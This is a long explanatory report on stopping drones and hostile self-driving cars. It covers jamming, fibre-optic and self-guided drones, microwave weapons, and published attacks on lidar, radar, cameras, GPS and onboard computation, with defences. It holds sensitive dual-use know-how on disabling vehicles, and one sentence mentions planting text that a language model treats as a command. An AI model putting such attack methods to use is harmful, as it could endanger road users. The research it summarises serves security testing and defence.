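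The simplest way to defeat a jammer is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre, hardly thicker than a hair, which unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. The drone also emits no radio signal that could warn soldiers of its approach.

Molloy reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert, first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024, and that Ukraine had copied them a week later. One Ukrainian manufacturer said his company had built a version in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000. Fibre production grew, and by January 2026 the drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports put the range at 40 to 50 kilometres, with Russia trying to reach 65.

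Fibre-optic drones can also operate where radio would fail even without jamming. They fly down corridors and stairwells into basements, and some land beside a road to wait for a vehicle. Pilots sometimes use one to destroy a jamming station, after which ordinary radio-controlled drones can follow.

These advantages come with physical drawbacks. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns more slowly. The fibre snags on trees, and in wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. Nets also work against these drones. Discarded fibre now covers some fields so thickly that it winds around vehicles' wheels and stops them, and it entangles other drones.

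### Guidance on board

The other response to jamming is to let the drone steer itself for the last part of its flight. The pilot flies it to the area by radio, finds a target in the video and marks it. A small onboard computer then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link works, but the drone can continue without them.

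Target-recognition software defeats a portable jammer because it locks on from outside the jammer's radius of 200 to 300 metres. In combat, the average lock-on distance is about 1 kilometre, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes 18 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and without onboard guidance it would receive no commands during that time. One widely used system, VGI-9, can also hold the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area on the way, so that the pilot can resume control on the far side.

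The same CSIS study has the best available hit rates. Pilots told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. CSIS estimates that onboard guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that a target which used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. The drone counts are consistent with the success rates. If each drone hits with probability *p*, one hit takes an average of 1/*p* drones, which is between five and ten at 10–20% and about 1.3 at 70–80%.

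The improvement reflects more than resistance to jamming. Onboard guidance also helps inexperienced pilots, removes a signal delay of two to three seconds, and keeps working when the drone drops behind a hill and loses its link. The estimates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who did not compare the two kinds of drone under controlled conditions. "Hit" is also a fairly loose term, since the software can usually guide the drone to a tank but not reliably to the tank's weakest point.

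Few drones had such guidance when CSIS collected these figures. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with it in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine's military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones.

The newest evidence suggests that the technology has not spread so easily. Molloy, whose research runs to June 2026, describes drones with AI guidance for the final approach as "immature and unreliable at scale" and says they may mature within one to five years. This is hard to reconcile with the early figures of a 70–80% success rate, unless those came from favourable conditions or especially capable units.

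Full autonomy is rarer still. In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both sides were adding limited machine-learning functions, such as homing and target lock, as a step toward fully AI-controlled drones. Three months later, Ukraine reportedly became the first country to use an autonomous drone swarm in combat. The drones are thought to coordinate and strike with minimal human input.

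Drones can already navigate without satellites, which is an easier task than choosing a target. A manufacturer whom Molloy interviewed described loading reconnaissance photographs into a drone, which compares them with the view from a downward-facing camera. Other drones estimate their position from airspeed and a compass. If a drone navigates this way and sends and receives nothing, a jammer has no signal to disrupt. Another interviewee thought a strong electromagnetic pulse might destroy such a drone, but only if the defenders knew where it was, and that the pulse would also do considerable damage to other systems.

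### Microwave weapons against swarms

Microwave weapons attack the electronics that every drone needs to stay in the air. Their pulses can disrupt the flight controller, the power supply or the processor. A temporary fault may be enough, since a drone can fall while its flight controller restarts, and the crash may cause permanent damage.

The best-known microwave weapon is Leonidas, from Epirus, the American company that tested a similar device on boat motors. It uses many semiconductor amplifiers instead of one large vacuum tube, and software shapes and steers the beam. On 26 August 2025, Epirus demonstrated it at Camp Atterbury, a military site in Indiana, and reported that the weapon disabled all 61 drones flown against it.

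The first 12 drones flew in four scenarios, according to Epirus (2025). In the first, Leonidas disabled three drones on one side and then three on the other. In the second, an audience member picked one of two drones flying close together, and Leonidas disabled it, leaving the other flying until a second shot. In the third, it brought down a single drone inside a safe zone chosen in advance, and in the fourth, it stopped three drones at different distances simultaneously. Finally, one pulse disabled a swarm of 49 drones of two types. Axios, the only news outlet present, confirms that all 49 quadcopters went down at once (*Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds*, 2025).

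All 61 drones fell, but they were not independent tests, because 49 of them were hit by the same pulse at the same moment and they were of only two types. If they had been independent, the result would have been strong statistical evidence, since 61 drones with a 5% chance each of surviving would all have fallen only about 4% of the time (0.95⁶¹). Another model, with different wiring, might have kept flying.

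Epirus did not disclose how far away the drones were, how much power the weapon used or what field strength reached them. It said it had kept within the site's range restrictions and arranged the event to suit the audience. The hardware dated from 2022. The company expects a version unveiled in July 2025 to more than double the range, but outsiders cannot convert that to metres without a starting figure.

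In December 2025 Epirus tested a vehicle-mounted version of Leonidas on a fibre-optic FPV drone at a US government range. Army Recognition's *U.S. Demonstrates Microwave Weapon Defeating Fiber-Optic FPV Drones* (2026) describes company footage in which the drone is disabled. The result makes physical sense because the fibre protects only the pilot's commands, and the motors, flight controller and their metal wires are much the same as in other drones. Glass does not conduct electricity, so the fibre should neither help the pulse enter nor keep it out. The published account does not give the distance or number of attempts, so the test shows that the method can work on such a drone, but not how often.

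### Britain's trials and America's plans

Britain's radiowave weapon is a truck-mounted transmitter built by a group of companies led by Thales UK. According to a government press release, *British soldiers successfully test drone killer radiowave weapon for first time* (2024), it can disable targets up to 1 kilometre away at an estimated 10 pence a shot. That price presumably covers little more than electricity, since the government gave no cost for the weapon itself.

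In April 2025 the British Army announced that soldiers had used a microwave weapon to bring down two swarms of drones in a single engagement at a range in Wales, and more than 100 drones over all the trials. Each swarm had eight drones, according to The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025). The first British soldier to use the weapon said it would be a great asset "with improvements on range and power", according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms* by DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment agency.

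Thales tested an upgraded version in April 2026 with Teledyne e2v, the successor to the company behind the RF Safe-Stop car-stopper. The weapon brought down 80 1-kilogram quadcopters. In *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters*, Barton (2026) found that it took on the drones one at a time, with no swarm, and that the Ministry of Defence has not bought it. The company's announcement leaves out or plays down both facts. Thales says its new four-panel antenna increases the range, but does not say by how much.

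The US Army is further along. It received four microwave systems from Epirus in May 2024 and used at least one against a swarm during an exercise in the Philippines in April 2025. It later ordered two improved versions. The Army is also building its own weapon, the Honey Badger, and was testing a demonstrator in June 2026, according to an Army official cited in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (Rozouvan, 2026). The official said the Army was also pursuing a commercial alternative, and expected microwaves or other directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, to become the main defence against drones.

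In April 2026 the Californian antenna company ThinKom announced Alecto, a competing microwave weapon small enough for a light infantry vehicle. The company says Alecto's vacuum tubes give it a far higher peak power density than semiconductor systems, and that its antenna technology has handled gigawatt-level power in tests. Defence Blog's *California firm builds microwave drone killer that fits on a squad vehicle* (2026) reports these claims but no results against drones.

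### Range, shielding and friendly electronics

FPV pilots may accelerate to 180 km/h for the final attack, and at that speed a drone covers one kilometre in 20 seconds. A microwave weapon can work in that time because its effect is almost instant, but something else has to detect the drone first. That is difficult if the drone is small, flies low and sends no radio signals.

A designer can extend a microwave weapon's range by generating more power or focusing it better. With the same total power, an antenna with four times the area produces a beam about four times as intense at its centre, enough to double the range. The beam is also narrower, so it needs more accurate aiming and covers fewer drones at once. A weapon that can disable a swarm with one pulse at short range may therefore have to disable distant drones one by one.

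One specialist whom Molloy interviewed called microwave weapons "easy to counter" with reflective materials on the drone. These materials make a drone more visible to radar, but an attacker could exploit that by sending conspicuous decoys ahead of the real weapon. Shielding also adds weight, and a small quadcopter can carry little extra. A self-guided drone needs no control antenna, which removes one path for the pulse, but its camera and motors still need openings or wires. None of the companies has published a test against a deliberately shielded drone.

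Claims about effects on friendly electronics are equally hard to check. Epirus describes its pulse as "low-collateral", and the demonstration in which one drone fell while its neighbour kept flying partly supports this. The company attributes the result to precise control of the waveform, but nobody else can work out how wide the danger zone was without the drones' spacing and their distance from the antenna. ThinKom says Alecto meets US military standards for radiation hazards to people, fuel and ordnance, but meeting those standards does not show what would happen to a nearby phone, car or hospital monitor.

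Even if the beam is precise, the disabled drone still falls. A Ukrainian specialist told Molloy that intercepted attack drones often lose control and crash into homes, and that no method of stopping them over a city is completely safe. Epirus chose where a single quadcopter dropped, but it is harder to control where 49 of them land.

### From the battlefield to the road

Jamming the data link would not by itself stop a car that drives by its own sensors and a stored map, which resembles a drone that compares the ground with stored photographs. A remotely driven car is more like an ordinary FPV drone, except that the car should stop when the link fails, whereas a drone pilot wants the drone to keep going.

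The war has produced little direct evidence about self-driving ground vehicles. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones. People still steered the machines remotely, and CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles. Hit rates for self-guided drones don't show how well a self-driving car would work, because the drones fly a short distance through open air towards one marked object, while a car has to follow a road for miles among other vehicles.

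Jamming would also do more harm in a city than at the front, where an army can accept that it will sometimes disable its own drones. If a driverless car uses the public mobile network, as the drones that attacked the Russian air bases did, jamming its connection could disrupt service for others nearby. A hostile vehicle could carry its own jammer and interfere with the radios of the people trying to stop it. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, Russia has begun fitting jammers to some attack drones to disrupt the Ukrainian drones that chase them, with mixed early results.

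Microwaves can disrupt a drone that has no radio link to jam, but results from quadcopters do not apply directly to cars. If a car's electronics were as sensitive as a drone's but sat behind a metal body that cut the field tenfold, a range of 1 kilometre would shrink to 100 metres. This is only an illustration, since a car's longer cables also pick up more energy. Still, 100 metres is much closer to the 50 metres that e2v claimed for its car-stopper than to the range of the anti-drone weapons. The British government says its weapon can also be used against threats on land, but the trials it has described involved only drones.

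A beam aimed at a drone usually points upwards, so most of the energy that misses goes into empty sky, whereas a beam aimed at a car continues along the street into the vehicles and buildings behind it. A quadcopter also drops almost at once when its controller fails, while a stalled car keeps rolling.

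## Blinding and deceiving a self-driving car's sensors

Someone can interfere with a self-driving car's sensors by drowning out or imitating the faint echoes and reflections they measure, without upsetting its electronics, as a microwave beam must. The computer, steering and brakes keep working, so the car may be able to stop itself, depending on the kind of error. It may brake for an obstacle that isn't there, or hit a real one it fails to detect.

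Nearly all the evidence comes from security researchers looking for weaknesses that manufacturers should fix. They usually count a crash as a successful attack, though it would be a failure for anyone trying to stop a hostile car safely.

### The Tesla experiments of 2016

*Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Xu and Liu, 2016) reported attacks on the ultrasonic sensors and radar of a Tesla Model S, and on a separate automotive camera. The Model S had driver assistance but could not drive itself without supervision, and it had no lidar.

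An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo. Cars use these sensors when parking to detect obstacles within about two metres. Jamming covers the echo with continuous ultrasound. The team jammed eight models of sensor in the laboratory and found two opposite errors. Some sensors registered the noise as an echo and reported an obstacle at zero distance. Others raised their detection threshold to filter out the noise, but this also filtered out the real echo, so they reported no obstacle.

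When jammed, the sensors on cars from Tesla, Audi, Volkswagen and Ford missed the obstacle and gave the driver no warning. The Tesla also hit obstacles while parking itself and while using "summon", a function that moves the car with nobody inside. The jammer had to be within about a metre of the car to cause these collisions. Someone jamming an unfamiliar car could not predict whether it would stop or hit an obstacle.

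The radar test used a stationary Tesla, two to three metres from a cart of equipment that the dashboard displayed as a car. The displayed car vanished when the team switched on the jamming and came back when they switched it off. They also changed the displayed distance by sending false echoes, but they found this effect by trial and error and could not control it precisely. Because the Tesla was standing still, the test did not show how the attacks would affect its driving.

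In a bench test of the camera, bright light aimed at the lens whitened the whole image, and a laser blinded the camera for about three seconds. At close range, the laser also damaged the camera permanently.

### From a camera or radar error to the brakes

Researchers have since found subtler ways to deceive cameras. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, stickers or projected images can make recognition software miss an object, mislabel it or report one that does not exist. The deception tends to weaken as the car gets close enough to need to brake. An attacker usually prepares the pattern in advance, but the camera's view of it changes as the car approaches, and nearby objects are harder to disguise because they fill more of the image.

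Sensor fusion can correct many of these errors. If the camera misses a pedestrian but the lidar measures something solid in the road, the car should brake. Sensor fusion helps less with traffic lights, because only the camera can tell red from green. Zhang and colleagues describe a laser attack that causes the camera software to misread a traffic light, which can make the car run a red light. Misreading a stop sign matters less if the car's stored map also marks the sign.

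Radar spoofing can add a false object, hide a real one or shift its apparent position. Hiding an object takes a strong signal, because the false transmission has to overpower the real echo, and the effect weakens with distance. Automatic emergency braking often uses radar, so a false echo could stop a car if radar alone triggers the brakes. If the software also requires a camera or lidar to detect the object, the false echo may have no effect.

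### False points and missing points

Lidar has attracted the most ambitious recent experiments, because robotaxis rely on it both to detect obstacles and to work out where they are. If a laser pulse returns after a time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance is

*ct* / 2

so a reflection that arrives after a tenth of a microsecond means an object 15 metres away. Engineers call the resulting three-dimensional picture a point cloud.

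An attacker with a laser can corrupt a lidar's data in two ways. An injection attack sends false reflections, which the lidar records as points on an object that isn't there. A removal attack, which works much like jamming, floods the lidar with light pulses so that it loses the real reflections.

Early injection attacks were weak. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed false reflections to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and it detected no obstacle. A real car about 7 metres ahead reflects far more points than the attack injected, spread over a much wider angle. Later attacks needed fewer points because they exploited weaknesses in the recognition software. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers a phantom vehicle 5 to 8 metres in front of the car and warns that, in simulation, a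 fast-moving car would brake hard enough to risk injury.

Manufacturers have since made lidars harder to deceive. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot easily predict when a false reflection should arrive. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in a pattern and reject reflections that don't match it. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes. Manufacturers added both features mainly to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

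### Lidar spoofing at 60 km/h

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported spoofing a moving car's lidar at speeds of up to 60 km/h and distances of up to 110 metres. Earlier experiments on moving targets had reached only about 5 km/h, and none had worked from more than 15 metres away.

A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road, towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The team tried to hide the pedestrian with a removal attack from the roadside. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and found no clear sign that higher speed made the attack harder. They tested one lidar without pulse fingerprinting and another with it, using a different attack and different recognition software for each.

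The results at 60 km/h show how much the attack's effectiveness depended on distance and on the lidar. The "no attack" columns show how often the software detected the pedestrian under normal conditions.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack success | No fingerprinting: detection with no attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detection with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
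| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

Sato and colleagues take 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, which implies an emergency stop at about 7 metres per second squared. At the EU's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared, the car would need about 35 metres. With the lidar without fingerprinting, the attack therefore hid the pedestrian almost continuously until it was nearly too late to brake.

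The result for the fingerprinted lidar is harder to interpret because some of the attack's apparent success at short range may reflect the software's poor detection. The attack succeeded 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, but the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range even with no attack.

A person was driving in these runs, so they did not show how a self-driving car would react. The team tested this with a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. When the team hid the inflatable with a removal attack, the vehicle drove into it at 5 km/h. When they injected a phantom wall into the vehicle's path as it travelled at 15 km/h, it stopped and stayed still while the attack lasted.

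The phantom-wall test is the closest of these experiments to a practical way of stopping a hostile car, but the team ran it at low speed against an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. In the separate runs at 60 km/h, they injected about 1,000 false points at a distance of around 20 metres. They argue that this would cause hard braking, but no self-driving system was controlling the car.

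One advantage of an injection attack over a removal attack is that it may need to work for only a few frames, the successive pictures that the lidar takes. A removal attack has to keep working, because tracking software keeps a record of objects between frames. Suppose a removal attack has a 90% chance of hiding a pedestrian in each frame, independently, and the lidar takes ten frames a second. The chance that the pedestrian stays hidden for a full second is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real frames are not independent, but the example shows why a high success rate per frame may still leave a car enough information to brake.

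### Phantoms made with mirrors

Mirrors can produce similar errors without a laser. A lidar pulse that strikes a mirror may bounce to another surface and return by the same route. The lidar cannot detect the bend in the path, so it places that surface behind the mirror, where the road may be empty. At another angle, a mirror can deflect pulses away from a real object, making a patch of ground appear in its place in the point cloud.

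*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a closed parking lot with an electric Kia Soul running Autoware. The car drove itself at 8 km/h towards a turn where the team had placed mirrors. Its software classified the reflection as a vehicle, with up to 74% confidence, and the car stopped in every successful attack. Depending on the angle of the mirrors, it stopped well before the turn, partway through it or abruptly within a few metres of the phantom vehicle.

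In a separate test, a mirror hid a traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car, and the software marked the space as free. Pulse fingerprinting would not detect either attack, because the reflections come from the lidar's own pulses.

Yahia and colleagues also simulated what might happen to the traffic behind. A car travelling at just over 25 km/h detected a phantom and stopped within about a second, and the car following it hit it. The same happened with all three mirror arrangements for which they list results. The following car used a simple rule for keeping its distance, so the simulation shows that phantom braking can cause a collision, but not how often human drivers would fail to stop.

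### A false position from satellites

Satellite navigation spoofing gives the car a false location but doesn't affect how it detects nearby objects. The attacker usually starts with a signal that closely matches the real one, gradually overpowers the real signal, and then shifts the reported position away from the car's true position.

In June 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed the GPS receiver of a small unmanned helicopter at White Sands, New Mexico. The false signal made the helicopter appear to be rising, so its autopilot sent it down, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

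A driverless car is harder to mislead because it combines the satellite position with other measurements. Suppose the satellite receiver has a typical error of σ_G and the lidar-based position has a typical error of σ_L. If the errors are independent, the best average of the two gives the satellite position a weight of

σ_L² / (σ_G² + σ_L²)

If the typical errors are 1 metre for the satellite receiver and 0.1 metres for the lidar, the satellite position gets about 1% of the weight in the car's estimate of its position. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by 3 metres moves the estimate by only 3 centimetres. But if the lidar position becomes as uncertain as the satellite one, each gets half the weight, and the same attack moves the estimate by 1.5 metres.

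The FusionRipper attack exploits moments like this. It applies a small sideways error and waits for signs that the satellite position is gaining influence, then increases the error quickly. *Drift with Devil* (2020), the study that introduced FusionRipper, tested it on six recorded drives. With the best settings for each drive, it produced an error large enough to take the car off the road in 97% to 100% of attempts, and onto the wrong side of the road in 91% to 98%. Attacks lasting at least two minutes took less than 30 seconds on average to succeed.

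These rates are impressive because the software under attack included Apollo's own sensor fusion. They are still a best case, because an attacker on a real road would not know the best settings in advance. Zhang and colleagues add that spoofing usually cannot control a position to better than a few metres, and that the main difficulty is sustaining the false signal without interruption. Spoofing might push a hostile car out of its lane, but could not reliably steer it to a safe place.

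A wrong position can also cause errors elsewhere in the software. Zhang and colleagues added errors of less than a metre to a self-driving car's position in recorded driving data. In one case the software detected another car correctly but wrongly predicted that it would accelerate towards the self-driving car.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using lane detection as a defence, by checking the car's calculated position against the lane markings. If the calculated position puts the car in the middle of its lane but the camera shows it crossing the line, the mismatch is evidence of an attack. The check needs visible markings, so it would be less useful on a snow-covered road.

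### Attacking the lidar map

Satellite spoofing does not affect how a car matches lidar measurements to its stored map, but two recent studies show that lidar spoofing can disrupt lidar-based positioning.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked a ground robot outdoors from up to 50 metres away. They used its lidar data to test three positioning programs, only one of which relied on a map made in advance. A removal attack caused an error of 4.2 metres in the map-based program, and 6.1 and 8.4 metres in the other two. Injection attacks caused smaller errors, of 2.8 metres in the map-based program and up to 4.8 metres in the others. According to the paper, a car needs to drift only 0.29 metres to touch the lane line on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway.

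These are errors in the robot's estimated position, and the team did not test how far a car steering by that estimate would have strayed from its lane. They also capped the lidar's range at 50 metres, which gave it fewer distant landmarks, and used no other sensors. In simulation, an attacker who chose the best place caused errors of 11 to 14 metres, while one who chose at random caused an average error of about 1 metre. The method worked best in open areas where most of the useful landmarks lay in one direction.

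*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes an attack designed for streets and buildings with plenty of landmarks. The attack injects a false wall that moves, which disrupted positioning more than a stationary one. The researchers simulated attacks at 100 places along each of three recorded routes and counted an error of 3 metres or more as a success. The moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for the older method. Two of the three programs they tested also used inertial sensors, so adding those sensors did not by itself prevent the attack.

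An indoor experiment with a real laser had a success rate of nearly 100%, but the target was a lidar and an inertial sensor on a test rig, not a car. The team ran each program 100 times on each recording, with different random starting conditions. These repeated runs show that the result did not depend on chance in the software, but they are much weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks. The programs also mapped the surroundings as they went, whereas a robotaxi can compare its measurements with a detailed map made in advance.

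The same study proposes a defence that checks the lidar against the car's inertial sensors and wheel measurements, which track distance and direction independently. If the speed or direction calculated from the lidar suddenly differs from theirs, the software can discard the lidar position and rely on the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, this method detected 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The car can manage without the lidar only during a short attack, because inertial errors accumulate over time.

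### How many attacks would survive in a complete car?

Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combined several sensors. Nobody knows how many of the other 55 would fail in a complete car, so published success rates against a single sensor are a poor guide to whether an attack would work on the whole vehicle.

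The review describes a published experiment in which researchers placed objects around a parked car so that a self-driving car's software would misjudge the parked car's position and predict that it was about to move. The self-driving car might then brake to give way. This attack would fail against Apollo because Apollo does not predict the movement of nearly stationary objects.

Sensor fusion can fail. *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems* (Butcher, 2022) reports that engineers at Duke University changed the apparent distance of nearby objects without the system detecting the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the lidar data, in an area chosen so that lidar dominates the combined result. An attacker can also place a specially shaped object in the road that both camera and lidar miss.

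Other defences check for physical inconsistencies. A solid object should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it, and should not jump several metres between frames. A thermal camera can help detect mirror attacks. In tests by Yahia and colleagues, it showed no heat where the lidar detected a phantom car, and showed the mirror as a cool patch against warmer asphalt. Hot weather reduces that contrast, and thermal cameras have lower resolution than ordinary ones. A removal attack leaves an unusual random pattern in the point cloud, which Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise easily.

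Detecting an attack doesn't settle how the car should respond. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as a human driver would in fog, but acknowledge that the right response depends on the situation. False alarms also matter, because a car that stopped for each one would become a hazard itself. A detector that checked once a second and wrongly reported an attack once in 10,000 checks would raise a false alarm about every three hours of driving, far more often than a typical car would meet a real attacker.

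*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that radio interference with a lidar's circuits can make the lidar malfunction, even though manufacturers test its resistance to such interference. A related method targets the wiring between the sensors and the computer.

### Could a phantom stop a hostile car?

A phantom obstacle is the only error in these experiments that could plausibly stop a car safely. The car brakes itself and can keep steering, which is much better than rolling with a dead engine. The Autoware vehicles in both the laser and mirror tests stopped this way.

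The other errors are much more dangerous. Hiding an obstacle makes a collision more likely, and a false position can send a car into oncoming traffic or onto a pavement. A well-designed car may slow down and stop when a sensor is blinded, but only if its software detects the problem and still follows its safety rules. A hostile program might keep driving with less information about the people in front of the car.

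A phantom obstacle works only if the hostile program responds to it. It may stop an otherwise normal robotaxi, but it won't stop a car whose collision avoidance is off. A program could also compare the lidar with the cameras, identify the obstacle as false and drive through it.

A real obstacle appears to every sensor at once, and it blocks the car even if the car's program ignores it. A phantom is attractive mainly because nobody has to put a vehicle or a person in the car's path, and there is no impact if the car mistakenly decides to drive through it. That could be useful against a slow car whose collision avoidance is known to work, but a remote stop command might then work as well.

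Police would also need to know which sensors the car has and how its software combines them. A method that works on an older lidar may fail on a newer one, and the operator may change the software overnight. The self-driving vehicles in the laser and mirror tests ran open-source software, so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial robotaxi would respond, since its manufacturer may have added secret defences.

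Sato and colleagues warned companies that use lidar before publishing their results, so that the companies could protect their cars. Each successful repair would remove a weakness that police might have wanted to use. Leaving the weakness in place would keep it available to police, but criminals could also use it to stop an ambulance or make a passenger's car miss a pedestrian.

Each method poses different risks to other road users. A laser can target one car, but its light may be dangerous to people's eyes, and participants who might be exposed in Sato's experiments wore protective goggles. A mirror may affect every lidar-equipped car that passes. False satellite signals spread much farther and can mislead other receivers nearby. Radio law prohibits most people from jamming real satellite signals. Even a perfectly aimed phantom can cause a crash if the driver behind sees an empty road and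 doesn't expect the car in front to brake.

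## Disrupting the computation itself

A driverless car can fail even when its sensors are accurate and its radio works, because its computer may receive garbled data, run too slowly or follow the wrong instructions. Researchers have deliberately caused all of these failures by corrupting the signals on a drone's internal wiring, showing cameras scenes that take too long to process, and planting text that a language model treats as a command. These methods need far less power than a microwave beam that upsets an engine controller, but the defender usually has to know more about the target.

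### Interference on a drone's internal wiring

A quadcopter uses an inertial measurement unit to balance. This chip typically contains a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer, and it sends their readings to the flight controller as digital pulses. One line carries the data and another carries a clock signal, which sets when the controller reads each bit. If interference distorts the clock signal, the controller reads the bits at the wrong moments and gets garbled readings, even when the chip sent a correct message.

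Earlier researchers had attacked drones' sensors with sound, which makes the moving parts of a gyroscope vibrate. That method needs a different pitch for each sensor model, and a cheap plastic cover blocks it. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, instead aimed radio interference at the connection between sensor and controller. The team, mostly from the South Korean university KAIST, tested five controller boards and six sensors. Each board model was most sensitive at its own frequency, whichever sensor was attached. Several copies of the same board behaved almost identically, so measurements from one should apply to the others.

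In a simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground 1.07 seconds after the interference began. A stone dropped from that height would take the same time, so the rotors were providing almost no useful lift.

The team then tested a real drone that ran open-source flight software, on a frame that let it hover and tilt but not fly away. Interference from 0.44 and 2.4 metres away immediately corrupted the readings. The rotors spun erratically, some briefly stopped, and the drone lost its balance. The rotor commands went wrong within 0.025 seconds of the first bad reading.

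Commercial controllers were much harder to disrupt. A Pixhawk4 board took 47 times as much power as the hobbyist Arduino boards the team used in most of its tests, and the board from a DJI Mavic Pro took 98 times as much. Even then, the interference worked only at about half a metre or less. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the interference standards that commercial boards have to meet.

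The team did not bring down a commercial drone in free flight. Radio rules confined their strong transmissions to a shielded chamber, which also blocks satellite navigation. According to the team's web page *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, the Pixhawk drone could not hover without satellite signals, and the DJI drone needed at least 15 metres of height. The paper's figures for a range of 100 metres are calculations. Increasing the range from 0.5 to 100 metres, a factor of 200, takes 40,000 times the power with the same antenna.

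To use this method, a defender would have to recognise the model of an approaching drone and look up its weak frequency in a database prepared in advance. That is plausible for a mass-produced drone. A home-built one may contain a more vulnerable board, but the defender might not know which board it has.

The interference does no permanent damage, and the readings should recover when it ends, but a drone flying a few metres up will have crashed by then. Preventing the crash in software would be difficult, because the recovery methods Jang and colleagues reviewed take 0.2 to 1 second to respond.

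Shielding works better. Aluminium foil over the controller board prevented the corruption, but foil over only the sensor and wires did not, which showed that the board was acting as the antenna. However, a metal cover costs more than a plastic one, traps heat, disturbs the magnetometer and can block the drone's own radio. Blocking the radio would not matter to a self-guided drone that has no radio link.

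Other teams have interfered with internal connections. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments that flipped individual bits and one that sent false commands to the actuators of a small unmanned plane. One of the teams proposed a countermeasure.

Jang and colleagues also showed that interference can disrupt image sensors of a kind used in autonomous vehicles. As with other camera attacks, a car targeted this way might stop or miss a pedestrian.

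### Scenes that take too long to process

Suppose a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and the computer finishes processing each one before the next arrives. At 50 km/h, the car moves 1.4 metres between pictures. If processing falls a second behind, the car travels 14 metres before it reacts to a picture. Normal braking takes another 24 metres, so the car needs 38 metres to stop.

Some scenes take longer to process than others. Object-detection software first proposes many overlapping boxes, each of which may contain a car or a person, and then compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. The number of pairs among *n* boxes is

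*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. A pattern that produces thousands of false boxes therefore slows the software down. Most detectors limit the damage by capping the number of boxes they pass on.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around the cap. The car's tracking software keeps an object in memory for a while after it disappears, in case something is hiding it. The attack makes false objects appear in one part of the image and then in another, so they accumulate in the tracker's memory. For example, if the detector passes on 100 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost objects for 30 frames, up to 3,000 false objects can build up. Matching them all against 100 new boxes takes 300,000 comparisons, instead of 10,000 if the tracker held only 100 objects.

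The researchers tested four tracking systems on three graphics cards. On the combination they considered most realistic, the delay was 1,082 milliseconds, compared with 411 for an earlier attack. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in 1,082 milliseconds. Across all combinations, the delay ranged from about 0.6 to 4.1 seconds.

They then added delays based on these measurements to the Apollo driving software in a simulator. In one scenario, another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other, the car approached a junction with a stop sign. The simulated car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%) and never crashed without the attack.

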